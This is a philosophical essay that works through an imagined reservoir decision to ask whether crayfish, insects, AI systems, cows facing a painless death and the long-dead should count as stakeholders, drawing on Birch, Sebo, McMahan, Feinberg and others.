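| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
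|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | substantial |
| Squid | 4 | substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | below the lowest grade |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | below the lowest grade |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | below the lowest grade |
| Nautiluses | 1 | below the lowest grade |

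A low number here mostly reflects a lack of research. The reviewers weren't confident that any group *failed* any criterion, and scientists have barely studied nautiluses or penaeid shrimps.

The review nevertheless recommended that the law cover every cephalopod and decapod. It argued that existing law already generalises from laboratory rats to all vertebrates, so it would be consistent to generalise in the same way from octopuses and crabs. Birch later added a more practical reason, that the government needed a single line and hardly anyone outside zoology knows the name of the suborder that contains penaeid shrimps. British law therefore protects these shrimps, which include most of what shops sell as king prawns, although under Birch's own test they are only investigation priorities and not yet sentience candidates.

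It may be too strong to say that the UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* "protects" animals, because it doesn't ban anything. It requires a minister to set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The minister must then respond to Parliament within three months. The committee's recommendations have to respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, and Defra adds that animal welfare needn't take precedence over other considerations.

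This comes close to putting the animals on a stakeholder list, because ministers may have to explain how they took the animals into account. If the valley were in Britain, the Act would cover the crayfish but not the council's decision, because the Act applies only to national government policy. Ministers can extend the Act to other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve.

### Insects, roundworms and AI systems

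Entomologists long doubted that insects feel pain, because insects often behave normally after severe injuries. One group of researchers reported that a locust kept feeding while a mantis ate it.

Newer experiments suggest that insects may be sentient. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees sugar solution on heated pads. The bees accepted hotter pads when the solution was sweeter, and they seemed to weigh heat against sweetness before landing. In the same year, other researchers taught fruit flies to connect a visual cue with an event that came after a gap. Distracting the flies during the gap disrupted their learning, which suggests that they had to pay attention. In humans, this kind of learning seems to involve conscious perception.

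Researchers have never tested most insect species for signs of sentience. Birch nevertheless proposes that all adult insects are sentience candidates, because they all have a central complex, a brain structure that seems to do much the same job as the vertebrate midbrain. People already generalise about fish from shared brain structures and tests on a few species, and he thinks treating insects differently would be a double standard. He admits this is a delicate judgement and that another panel of experts could reasonably disagree. He classes insect larvae, spiders and snails as investigation priorities instead.

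The eight criteria may work poorly for insects because they focus on pain. An animal might feel frustration or pleasure without feeling pain as a mammal does. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* therefore argues that legal protection should cover other aspects of experience too. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues keep the general approach and try to improve it.

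Roundworms show that a criterion can mislead. A hungry roundworm will cross a dangerously dry surface to reach an attractive smell, but a well-fed one won't. This looks like the bumblebees' trade-off, but a single connection between two nerve cells probably explains it, with hunger reducing the worm's sensitivity to danger. Birch therefore doesn't count it as evidence of sentience, though he thinks roundworms deserve more research.

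Behaviour is an even worse guide with AI systems. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could write convincingly about pain without feeling any. Birch would discount any sign of sentience that a system or its designers might have learned to produce because people take it as evidence. He would instead look inside the system for features that some theories connect with consciousness. One is a *global workspace*, which makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. If a system had developed something like this without anyone building it in, he would call the system a sentience candidate.

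This is reasonable, but it relies on theories that are all in dispute. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* argued in 2024 that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious, robustly agentic, or both in the near future. A system could fit that description through agency alone. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but that doesn't supply the missing evidence of sentience, because intelligence and sentience can each exist without the other. A faithful simulation of an animal's brain might feel something without being intelligent. Bradley and Saad report that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the 302 nerve cells of a roundworm, and only imperfectly.

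### One chance in a thousand

The philosopher Jeff Sebo would set a lower bar than Birch. In the podcast interview *Jeff Sebo* (2025), from Examining Ethics, he proposes that we give a being at least a little consideration if there is a realistic, non-negligible chance that it matters for its own sake.

Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long suggest counting a chance as non-negligible if it is at least 1 in 1,000. They chose this figure for the sake of argument and think the right one is much lower. Philosophers who think we may ignore tiny risks mostly put the cut-off between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 quadrillion.

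To see how the proposals differ, suppose the council gives the following probabilities that three of the valley's inhabitants are sentient. The numbers are invented.

| | Probability of sentience | Evidence-based candidacy | Cut-off of 1 in 1,000 | Weighting by probability, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crayfish | 0.6 | listed | listed | listed, with weight 0.6 |
| Roundworm | 0.05 | not listed, but a priority for research | listed | listed, with weight 0.05 |
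| Weir controller | 0.0001 | not listed | not listed | listed, with weight 0.0001 |

Birch's test doesn't use the probabilities. A probability of 0.05 could come from years of experiments or from a guess, and the other two rules treat both cases alike, even though only the experiments would help the council design a precaution.

The rules also do not specify how much each listed being counts. Suppose the drained stretch of river contains 1,000 crayfish and a million roundworms, and that each animal would lose the same amount if it were sentient. Weighting each animal by its probability of sentience gives the crayfish a total of 600 and the roundworms 50,000, so the worms dominate the decision even though they probably feel nothing. If the council instead gave full weight to every animal above the cut-off, the worms would outweigh the crayfish by a thousand to one.

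A roundworm may be capable of much less suffering than a crayfish. If it could suffer only a ten-thousandth as much, the worms' total would fall from 50,000 to 5. The council's conclusion now depends almost entirely on this ratio, which nobody knows how to measure.

Being on the list also doesn't mean that every possible effect counts. If there is a 5% chance that a roundworm can be harmed at all, and a 1% chance that moving an access road would harm it if it can be, the overall chance of harm is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. A council that applied the cut-off to effects as well as beings could ignore that risk.

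### Arbitrary cut-offs and endless lists

Any numerical cut-off looks arbitrary. It is hard to believe that a being with a 1 in 999 chance of sentience deserves consideration but one with a 1 in 1,001 chance deserves none. This is less worrying if beings above the cut-off are also weighted by their probability of sentience, because one that barely qualifies then gets only about a thousandth of full weight, though it becomes worrying again when there are trillions of such beings.

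Birch avoids the numerical cut-off, but somebody still has to judge when ignoring the evidence becomes irresponsible, and he says openly that this is partly a value judgement. People can at least use experiments to argue about where his line falls, whereas it is hard to imagine what would show that the weir controller's probability was 0.0001 and not 0.002, which is high enough to pass the cut-off.

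Sebo accepts that his list might include plants, fungi and microscopic organisms, but he thinks we can develop manageable ways of considering them all. Birch's list is shorter, but it still includes at least a million species of insect. When people ask whether they may still walk or drive, he replies that we owe a candidate for sentience only proportionate precautions, and that sometimes no precaution would be proportionate.

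The length of the list matters less than whether listing a being gives anyone something to do. This is a good reason for Birch to require evidence rich enough to guide precautions. But under this requirement, a being can stay off the list merely because nobody has studied it. A company that farmed insect larvae would then have a reason to keep them unstudied. To address this, Birch proposes licensing such companies and making them pay for the research where necessary.

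Lakhany objects that Birch can't exclude plants without taking sides. Birch counts *biopsychism*, the view that all living things are conscious, as a position reasonable people can hold. If he takes it into account, every plant and bacterium becomes a candidate, and the test no longer guides anyone. If he insists on scientific evidence of the kind he accepts for animals, he makes a theoretical commitment that his framework was supposed to avoid.

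Lakhany seems right that the test isn't neutral. Birch defends it by arguing that biopsychists can believe their view and still admit that it is too speculative to base policy on. Courts already treat biopsychism this way when they allow doctors to take organs from brain-dead donors whose other tissues are alive. That makes Birch's commitment modest, but some biopsychists will still reject it.

### Being unsure whether sentience matters

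So far the uncertainty has been about facts, such as whether a crayfish feels pain. The council might also be unsure about values. It could be certain that the willow feels nothing and still think the biocentrists might be right that the willow's good matters.

Sebo's rule covers both kinds of uncertainty. If the council gives biocentrism even a 1 in 100 chance of being true, the willow easily passes a cut-off of 1 in 1,000. The controller may pass too. Suppose the council thinks that, if biocentrism is true, there is a 1 in 10 chance that machines have interests that count in the same way. This adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, to the 0.0001 chance that the controller is sentient, so its total chance of mattering is about 0.0011, just above the cut-off.

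Someone could object that moral uncertainty isn't like uncertainty about a crayfish's nervous system. If Godfrey-Smith is right that we decide how far moral concern extends, there may be no hidden fact about the willow for the council to bet on. Sebo answers that people can also be unsure of their own values. Even if ethics only expresses our deepest commitments, we can still bet on what those would be after we had thought more and removed the contradictions.

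That answer is fairly convincing about what belongs on the list, but it doesn't tell the council how to weigh the things on it. To compare the willow's drowning with a trout's pain, the council would need a shared scale for how bad the drowning is if biocentrism is true and how bad the pain is if sentientism is true, and neither view supplies one.

With a low cut-off, moral uncertainty also adds beings to the list but almost never removes any. A council that is 99 per cent sure that the willow doesn't matter still has to list it, and it can't take the trout off even if it is just as sure about the trout. Anyone who accepts the rule should therefore expect to list the beings that matter according to almost any view with a serious defender. These might include the river, if there is even a small chance that an ecosystem has interests of its own.

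## Does a painless death go against an animal's interests?

Suppose the reservoir would cover a pasture where a farmer grazes cows, and the cheapest plan is for a vet to kill them first, without causing them pain or fear. Hardly anyone doubts that cows are sentient, so they belong on the stakeholder list by nearly every test. But on the usual reading of the all-affected principle, a decision affects them only through their interests. If a painless death doesn't set back any of those interests, the council has to consider how the vet handles the cows, but not whether they live.

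Jeremy Bentham made suffering the test of moral concern for animals, and in the same discussion he defended eating them, as Delon recounts in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*. Bentham argued that animals don't dread the future as people do, that a butcher usually kills them faster than nature would, and that "they are never the worse for being dead".

Feinberg counted animals among the beings that can have rights, yet he wrote in 1974 that we normally have no duty to refrain from killing them, as long as we do it humanely, not wantonly, and for legitimate human purposes. He said this in passing, without arguing for it, while explaining why saving a species can matter more than saving one animal. He might have thought that a painless death doesn't harm a cow, or that it does but human interests usually outweigh the harm. His condition about wantonness fits the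 second view better, because it's hard to see why killing would need a good reason if it didn't harm the animal. On that view the council may kill the herd, but it must first weigh what the animals would lose by dying.

### The life a cow would have had

Cattle can live for thirty years or more, and farmers normally kill beef cattle at about three, according to the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*. The obvious case for saying that death harms them is that they lose the rest. The philosopher Ben Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, puts it like this:

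1. Death is bad for an individual if and only if it makes the individual's lifetime well-being lower than it would otherwise have been.
2. Death sometimes does this to a cow.
3. So death is sometimes bad for a cow.

Step 1 states the *deprivation account* of the badness of death. Step 2 needs only the assumption that pleasure is one of the good things in life. If a cow would have had years of grazing with little pain, her life as a whole contains less good when the vet ends it now. (Epicurus argued that death harms nobody, since the dead no longer exist, but that would apply to people as much as to cows.)

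The philosopher David Velleman rejects step 2. He holds that nothing can be good in itself for a being that couldn't care about it, and that a cow can't care about her life as a whole. In his view, her good moments don't add up to a good life, so there is no total for death to reduce.

Bradley compares two possible futures for the cow. In one, somebody tortures her until she dies, and in the other she is happy and free. If the good and bad moments in her life don't add up, neither future is better for her, which can't be right. He allows that some goods, such as a life story of early failure and later success, may benefit only those who can grasp the story. But pleasures can add up even if nobody considers the total. A class of children can be happier this year than last, although the class itself cares about nothing. I think most readers would agree that this refutes Velleman's argument,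 though Bradley admits that a cow may miss one kind of good that people have.

### Wanting to go on living

Other philosophers reject step 1. In his earlier work, Peter Singer was a preference utilitarian, who judged acts by whether they satisfy or thwart preferences. A being that doesn't understand that it exists over time can't prefer to go on living, so a painless death thwarts no such preference.

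Christopher Belshaw thinks death is bad for an animal only if it has a *categorical desire*, Bernard Williams's idea of a desire that isn't conditional on being alive. A bedridden woman who is tired of life may still want painkillers, but only if she is going to be alive, so this desire gives her no reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a novel does give someone a reason. Belshaw thinks cows have no categorical desires, but Sebo, in a review of *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, quotes him as allowing that elephants, chimpanzees, cetaceans and some birds might grasp the future well enough for death to be bad for them.

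Bradley has several replies. Suppose a cannonball kills a cow as she walks towards some grass. Her desire for the grass wasn't conditional on her still being alive, so death frustrated it. Even when death cancels a desire instead of frustrating it, the cow misses the satisfaction she would have had. She would also have formed new desires later and satisfied many of them.

The cannonball example doesn't prove much by itself, because the vet could wait until the cow had eaten her fill. The reply about later desires matters more, because if what she would have gone on to want and enjoy is part of her loss, she doesn't need any particular desire when she dies. Human infants also count against Belshaw's requirement, since they seem to have no projects that reach into the future, yet few people think death is no loss to them.

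Replying to critics in *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) moved some way towards their position. He accepted that animals anticipate the future to different degrees, mentioning experiments on scrub jays that seem to show such anticipation, and that our judgements about killing animals should reflect this. But he still doubted that a being with no preferences about the future has an interest in living on, except in a sense in which a merely possible being would also have an interest in coming into existence.

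### McMahan's discount

On the deprivation account, the younger the victim, the more life there is to lose, so the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist. If people begin to exist at conception, the worst death is that of a fertilised egg. McMahan finds this hard to believe, since hardly anyone thinks there is a great loss when something destroys the sperm and egg a moment before they fuse.

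His alternative is the *time-relative interest account*. It starts from a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's. A surgeon transplants the two halves of a dying man's brain into two different bodies, and both of the people who wake up remember his life. They are two people, so he can't be both of them. Yet the outcome seems about as good for him as surviving. Parfit concluded that what makes it rational to care about one's own future isn't identity, but the relations that normally come with it. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, lists three:

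- *psychological connections*, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or a desire and its later satisfaction, or the persistence of a character trait
- *psychological continuity*, which consists of overlapping chains of these connections
- *continuity of consciousness*, which holds as long as the same brain keeps its capacity for experience

Identity is all or nothing, but these relations can be strong or weak. McMahan infers that the strength of an individual's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be when it came and how closely these relations link the individual now to the individual then. *The Badness of Death* (2024) defends this account against three proposed counterexamples and treats Parfit's claim about identity as one of its central assumptions. Someone who rejects that claim has no reason to discount the interest when these relations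 are weak.

The simplest way to combine the two factors is to multiply them:

strength of present interest = value of the lost future × strength of the link to it

Suppose one of the cows would lose 10 units of good life by dying now, and her link to her later self is 0.2, where 1 is a perfect link. The strength of her present interest in living is 10 × 0.2, or 2. So a painless death sets back her interest in living, though that interest is weak.

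The discount makes a bigger difference when keeping her alive also harms her. The council could have her loaded onto a lorry and taken to a farm beyond the hills. She would lose 3 units from the stress, and this loss isn't discounted because she would suffer it now.

| | Good life after the move | Stress of the move | Balance for the cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted (deprivation) account | 10 | −3 | +7 |
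| Time-relative interest account | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | −3 | −1 |

The move is plainly good for her on the undiscounted account, but on McMahan's account it goes against her present interest, which the vet would serve better. McMahan's account gives the opposite result if the link is stronger than 0.3.

Multiplication is only an illustration, because McMahan leaves the relative weights of the two factors open. A single figure for the link is also too simple, because a cow is more closely linked to herself next month than to herself in ten years. The grass she would eat next month should therefore count for more than grass she would eat later. McMahan thinks an animal's pleasure in eating over the next month might by itself outweigh the extra pleasure people would get from her meat.

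### The cow next summer

If the cow survives the journey, next summer she will have a strong interest in eating grass. It seems odd to decide her future by considering only the interests she has today.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman raised a similar objection using the example of a sick horse called Tommy. If nobody treats Tommy, he will live comfortably for five years, suffer horribly for several months, and die. Surgery now would cause him two weeks of less severe suffering, followed by fifteen healthy years. Harman thought the account implies that Tommy should not have the surgery, because it discounts the distant agony but not the two weeks of suffering.

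McMahan answers that it doesn't, because all the interests an individual has over its life can give us reasons, not only its present ones. Tommy will be alive in five years whichever option his owner chooses. He will then have a strong interest in avoiding the agony, and his owner should take that interest into account now.

This reply can't be used for the cow, because one option is to kill her. Her interest in next summer's grass will exist only if the council spares her, so McMahan classes it as a merely possible interest. If merely possible interests in good things counted fully, there would be no discount, and McMahan could not use it to explain why a fetus loses less by dying than a twenty-year-old does.

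But ignoring them altogether has a troubling consequence. Suppose saving the cow instead gave her a few pleasant days worth 3 and then, years later, suffering worth −10. At a link of 0.2, the suffering would count for only −2, so the balance would be +1. The account would then imply that we should save her, even though the future she would have is worth −7 to her.

McMahan accepts that this is a counterexample to the account on its own, so he adds a principle about creating lives. If a life would be bad, that is a reason not to create it, but if it would be good, that is no reason to create it. Happiness can still make up for suffering within the same life. McMahan extends the principle to prolonging an animal's life. On this view, the later suffering counts in full, so it is better not to save the cow.

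Even with this repair, McMahan concedes that it may be better to let an animal like the cow in the first example die than to put her through the stress of being saved. He calls this implausible but "not highly implausible", which may be too lenient. An animal with no psychological links to its future beyond the next few moments is equally unrelated to everything that might happen to it later. McMahan therefore doesn't discount its future happiness when he weighs it against the stress, and he concludes that saving it is permissible. So a cow with a faint link to her future can fare worse than an animal with none, and it's hard to see why having some stake in her own future should count against saving her.

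Adding up interests from different times creates problems, which the blog post *stacking time relative interests* (2019) discusses. Suppose a good worth 10 lies three years ahead, and the cow's interest in it is 2 today, 4 next year, 6 the year after and 10 when it arrives. The sum is 22, more than twice what the good is worth. Simple addition would also favour distant goods over near ones, only because the cow has an interest in them for longer. McMahan needs to count later interests to answer Harman, so he also needs a way to do this without counting the same good more than once.

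### Grudges and plans

Nobody has a way to measure the links. McMahan ranks pigs above cows and cows above chickens without giving figures, and he suspects that only much simpler animals live entirely in the present. Singer thinks it is unclear whether any fish plan consciously, so the trout's link might be weaker than the cow's or close to zero.

Researchers could test how long an animal remembers a particular handler, or whether it will give up food now to get more tomorrow. Bradley quotes a newspaper report that cows bear grudges and nurture friendships. If they do, these are links, since a grudge connects an old injury to a present attitude. But a cow might remember a rough handler for years and never look forward to anything beyond the next feed. She would then score high on memory and low on anticipation, and McMahan's account has no rule for combining the scores.

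Much of what connects a person to herself next year is her temperament, her habits and whom she likes, and cows have all of these too. It is easy to overlook such traits and set the standard too high by thinking only of vivid memories and pension plans. A figure of 0.2 might therefore be too low, and the council would have to distinguish a link of 0.25 from one of 0.35 to know whether the lorry was in the cow's interest.

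A deeper doubt is whether links should matter so much. McMahan borrows another case from Williams, in which a process will erase all of a person's memories, desires and traits over the next hour while leaving her conscious, and then she will be tortured. She would be right to fear the torture. McMahan takes this to show that continuity of consciousness is enough for some self-concern, though he adds that it supports much less concern, if any, about pleasures or distant pains. He may be right, but a deprivation theorist can reasonably ask why pleasure should need a closer link than pain.

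### Infants, and a right not to be killed

McMahan's account gives a believable result for the fertilised egg and a more troubling one for newborn babies. Suppose a newborn would lose 1,000 units of good life and has a link of 0.01 to its future self, while a twenty-year-old would lose 800 and has a link of 0.8. Multiplying these figures gives the baby an interest in living of 10 and the adult an interest of 640. McMahan accepts that a newborn's interest is very weak. He doesn't think the wrongness of killing always depends on such interests, since it is seriously wrong to kill a man with one uneventful day left to live. But he explains this by the respect we owe to autonomous persons, which doesn't cover newborns because they aren't autonomous.

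Cochrane adopts a version of the discount and draws a very different conclusion. He gives three reasons why most animals have a weaker interest in continued life than most people do. They don't enjoy looking forward to things in the way people do, they have no chosen life goals, and they are less closely linked to their later selves. Even so, he argues that they have a right not to be killed in medical experiments:

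1. Some human beings, including babies and people with severe mental disabilities, have an equally weak interest in continued life.
2. If that interest is too weak to protect an animal from a painless but deadly experiment, it is too weak to protect these people.
3. It isn't too weak to protect these people.
4. So it isn't too weak to protect the animal.

One could object that a baby's future contains far more good than a dog's. Cochrane replies that this isn't true of some people with permanent disabilities. He adds that what counts is how much a life matters to the one living it. Poetry and friendship may be finer than walks and dinners, but a dog's life matters as much to the dog as a baby's does to the baby.

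The argument assumes that killing the baby is wrong because of its interests. Someone could instead appeal to the family's attachment or to the baby's membership of the human species, though Cochrane rejects species membership as a basis for rights. McMahan at least partly rejects step 3, since he believes that newborns are in principle replaceable in some circumstances. Readers who find that intolerable have a reason to side with Cochrane.

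To draw up the stakeholder list, the council doesn't need to decide whether the cow has a right. A right would probably forbid killing her merely to save the cost of a lorry, but even a weak interest without a right would have to be weighed against that cost.

### Killing one cow and breeding another

The farmer also proposes to use the compensation money to breed new cows on a hillside once the vet has killed the herd. The new cows wouldn't otherwise exist, and they will live at least as well as the old ones would have. She thinks this makes up for the killing.

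The idea is an old one. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, called this "the logic of the larder" and replied that only those who already exist can be better or worse off. Singer agreed with Salt in 1975, but changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*, which came out in 1979. His *replaceability argument*, as McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, reconstructs it, goes roughly as follows:

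1. Killing an animal that has no preferences about its future is bad only because it prevents future pleasure.
2. It makes no difference whose life the pleasure occurs in.
3. Creating another happy animal adds pleasure to the world.
4. So if a new animal's life contains at least as much pleasure as the old one would have had, the killing causes no net loss.

Singer wanted to stop the argument from applying to people. He proposed that creating a desire counts as a negative, which satisfying the desire only cancels, so a new person's satisfied desires can't compensate for thwarting someone's desire to live. McMahan objects that satisfying desires would then never do anyone any positive good. Singer has since become a hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, and Delon points out that he can therefore no longer use his earlier defence of persons.

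*Killing happy animals* (Višak, 2011) contrasts two forms of utilitarianism. The *total view* counts the welfare of everyone who might exist. The *prior existence view* counts only the welfare of those who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. Tännsjö used the same test to decide which future people we can affect. Suppose the cow would lose 10 units of welfare and her replacement would enjoy 12. On the total view, the result is a net gain of 2. On the prior existence view, it is a loss of 10, because the replacement will exist only if the farmer goes ahead, so her 12 units don't count. A utilitarian can therefore reject replaceability without believing in animal rights.

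The prior existence view has the same drawback as Tännsjö's argument about future people. It implies that if the farmer planned to breed a cow whose life would be worth −50, she would have no reason to refrain for the cow's sake. McMahan considers this enough to reject the view.

*Against Animal Replaceability* tries to avoid the problem by considering only the consequences of the killing itself. The new cow's life results from killing and then breeding, so it isn't a consequence of the killing alone and can't compensate for it. This works if we judge the vet's act separately, but the council is voting on the farmer's whole plan, and the new cow's life is a consequence of that plan.

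McMahan defends a weaker kind of replaceability, in which satisfying an existing individual's interest matters more than providing the same benefit by creating someone. With a link of 0.2, the cow's interest in living is 2 units, and her replacement would gain 12. If a benefit to a created animal counts for less than a sixth as much as one to an existing animal, the council should spare the cow. If it counts for more, the farmer may replace her. McMahan doesn't say what the fraction is. On his view, though, the cow has something at stake even if the decision goes against her. On Singer's argument, an animal with no preferences about its future has nothing at stake in a painless death, and the lost pleasure is a loss to the world.

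## Can the dead be affected by what we decide?

The reservoir would also cover a meadow. Its owner died forty years ago and left it in trust on condition that it stayed a meadow. Suppose the council has the legal power to override the trust, so the law doesn't settle what it should do. Flooding the meadow would plainly go against the owner's wishes, but it is less clear that it would affect him, because he no longer exists.

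Whether his death harmed him is a separate question. It may have deprived him of years of walks by the river, but that loss is the same whatever the council decides.

Epicurus's argument that death harms nobody, since the dead no longer exist, looks even stronger when we apply it to events after death. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, calls this the problem of the missing subject. If there is no afterlife, it goes roughly as follows:

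1. Something can be bad in itself for a person at a certain time only if the person exists at that time.
2. The landowner stopped existing when he died.
3. So nothing can be bad in itself for him at the time of the flood.
4. So the flood can't be bad for him.

Step 1 is about when the harm occurs, not when its cause does. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house may harm a child born there two years later, even though the child didn't exist at the time of the dumping. The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, because the flood might be bad for the landowner at some other time.

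### Interests that survive their owner

Feinberg thought he would have to stretch the interest principle "to near the breaking point" to cover the dead. He began with promises. If a trustee promises to look after a meadow once its owner has died, the death makes her duty fall due rather than cancelling it. If such promises lapsed at death, nobody would bother with wills or life insurance.

Feinberg admitted that a trustee's duty to keep her promise to a landowner could survive his death without his keeping any right. But a conscientious trustee thinks she owes it to the landowner to keep her promise. Feinberg thought the least paradoxical description was that some of the landowner's interests survive him, and that a proxy can press them as a proxy can press an animal's claims. He allowed that this might be "a kind of fiction", though one that most living people have a real interest in preserving.

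He also wrote that the trustee doesn't act for the landowner's good, because a dead man has no good of his own. This is awkward for him because one of his two reasons for the interest principle was that anything with rights must be able to benefit in its own person, and it is hard to see how someone with no good could benefit.

Feinberg's other argument is about libel. Suppose someone spreads a libel about you among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. They despise you for it, but you never find out. He held that this injures you anyway. If you did find out, you would be very upset because you thought something bad had already happened. If you cared only about avoiding distress and financial loss, news of harm to your reputation alone would leave you indifferent. So you have an interest in your good name as well as in not feeling hurt, and someone can set back your interest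 in your good name without causing you any hurt feelings.

Most legal systems punish a libel on a dead person only when it is really an attack on the living. Feinberg suspected that they rely on the maxim that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. If the slander example is right, not knowing about a libel doesn't rule out being harmed by it, whether the person is alive or dead.

But the victim of the slander is alive when it happens, as the emigrant is when the council gives away her field. The argument shows that being unable to feel the loss doesn't prove the landowner is unaffected, but it doesn't answer Epicurus's point that the dead no longer exist.

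### A wish that was going to fail

The philosopher George Pitcher wrote that the dead, if they exist at all, "are so much dust" (quoted in Franchitti, *I Owe It to Her*), and it is hard to see how anyone could wrong dust. In 1984 he proposed that the victim is the *ante-mortem* person, meaning the person as he was when alive, and not the *post-mortem* person, who is only a corpse and suffers nothing (Hauskeller 2017).

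Pitcher relied on a rough definition by which an event harms someone if it goes against one or more of their important desires or interests. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* quotes this definition and rejects it. The landowner had such a desire. If the council floods the meadow, then it was already true while he was alive that his wish would fail.

Feinberg adopted this answer in a book published the same year. In the 1970s he had suggested that interests themselves were the true subjects of harm. He now thought this view was bizarre because it treated them "as if each interest were a little person in its own right".

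Heathwood uses the example of a smoker called Mia to show that Pitcher's view doesn't require the flood to cause harm forty years in the past. Mia says that the cigarette she is smoking is her last, but five years later she smokes another. The later cigarette makes her statement false without causing anything to happen in the past, because the statement was about the future. The landowner's wish was also about the future. If the flood comes, it was true all along that his wish would fail, although nobody knew it and nothing in his life felt different.

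The philosopher James Stacey Taylor accepts this point about truth but thinks that defenders of posthumous harm still have to show that harm can also depend on later events without backward causation. Heathwood replies that the flood makes it true that the landowner had a frustrated desire. If having a frustrated desire is bad for a person while he has it, then it was bad for the landowner. Neither step involves backward causation, so the reply seems to succeed, but it relies heavily on the condition in the second step.

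Joan Callahan raised a different worry. If the harm came before the councillors acted, they would have been to blame forty years ago, when some of them weren't born. This worry is less serious because, as Raymond Belliotti pointed out, we can blame people only from the time they act, even if the harm they do happened earlier.

### Does a failed wish make a life worse?

Heathwood notes that two of the three main kinds of theory of well-being allow for posthumous harm. According to some theories, getting what you want is good for you, and you can want things that will happen after you die. According to others, goods such as knowledge make your life better, and whether you have them may also depend on later events. Only hedonism generally rules out posthumous harm, because the dead feel neither pleasure nor pain. Taylor argues against posthumous harm by defending hedonism.

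But even people who reject hedonism don't think every failed wish is a loss. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster on the boy's fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants to by then, staying at home seems no worse for him. The landowner no longer wants anything either, so why should his old wish count?

One reply is that the boy's wish depended on his still having it at fifty, whereas nobody wants their will carried out only if they still want it when they are dead. But even if the boy had insisted that he should ride whether or not he still wanted to, it seems fine for him to stay at home. Another reply is that the boy changed his mind and the landowner didn't. Heathwood answers that we could also ignore the boy's wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head.

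Perhaps the cases differ because the son at fifty has current wishes, which we can consult instead of his earlier ones, while the landowner can't form new wishes. This gives us some reason to treat the cases differently, but it doesn't prove that flooding the meadow harms the landowner.

Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that the dead can't be affected by what we decide. Nothing we do now can alter a single moment of a completed life, he said, so the dead have nothing left to gain or lose. He agreed with Feinberg that the dead man and the victim who never learns he was slandered are either both harmed or both unharmed, and he reluctantly concluded that neither is harmed. He suggested that we intuitively think otherwise partly because we doubt that the slander would never get back to its victim, and partly because we know about it and the victim doesn't.

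Partridge still thought it wrong to break promises to the dead. He argued that living people care about what will happen after they die and want to make arrangements for it. Alfred Nobel could set up his prizes only because he expected others to respect his will. If people ignored wills because the dead no longer care, nobody could rely on one, and the living would lose something valuable.

This resembles Louis Schwartz's claim that laws against cruelty to animals protect human feelings, but it is more convincing, because a tortured dog obviously has something at stake, whereas it is disputed whether the landowner has anything at stake now. Feinberg agreed that the whole practice of honouring wills is for the sake of the living, but he thought that a particular promise might still be for the sake of the dead.

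A secret promise makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the landowner had left no will, but a friend had promised him she would keep the meadow, and no one else alive knows. If she sells it to the power company, nobody will lose confidence in wills. Partridge can say that she acts wrongly because she breaks a rule that benefits everyone. But many people would add that she has let him down, which is harder to explain if he has no stake in what she does.

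On Partridge's view, the council has a reason to respect the trust, but the landowner isn't a stakeholder. The stakeholders are people alive now who want their own wishes respected after they die.

### Votes for the dead

If Pitcher is right, the all-affected principle has a surprising consequence. Bengtson (2020), in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle*, argues as follows:

1. If the all-affected principle is correct, and events after death can harm people or affect them legally, then a democracy should include dead people in its decisions.
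2. The principle is correct.
3. Events after death can harm people or affect them legally.
4. So a democracy should include dead people.

Bengtson's example of a legal effect is Steve Jobs, who received 141 patents after he died. Bengtson infers that Jobs would have a claim to take part in a decision about patent rules. Appealing to legal effects is the weaker way to support step 3. Lagerspetz thought that a mere change in legal position affects someone only in a tautological sense, and the patents seem to matter to Jobs only if he had an interest in them. So on the usual reading of the principle, the argument depends on posthumous interests.

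Dead people are in one way easier to include than trout or future generations, because they once had the chance to say what they wanted. In his doctoral thesis, *Who Should Decide?*, Bengtson (2020) suggests that people could write voting instructions into their wills for a trustee to follow. Alternatively, a third of legislators could have the right to delay a bill that conflicted significantly with the interests of the dead, or to demand a referendum on it.

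Bengtson works out what the principle implies without recommending it. He doubts the principle for other reasons, including that a vote doesn't always make people more self-governing. When more matters come under democratic control, each voter gains a little control over many other people's lives but loses much of the control they had over their own.

Most people would find votes for the dead absurd. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, points out that the dead don't have to live under the institutions they would help to choose, and can't learn what has changed since they died. The landowner, for example, never knew how much electricity the town would need. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account*, add that if most dead people had left instructions never to vote for a Black candidate, their votes might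 make it impossible for one to win.

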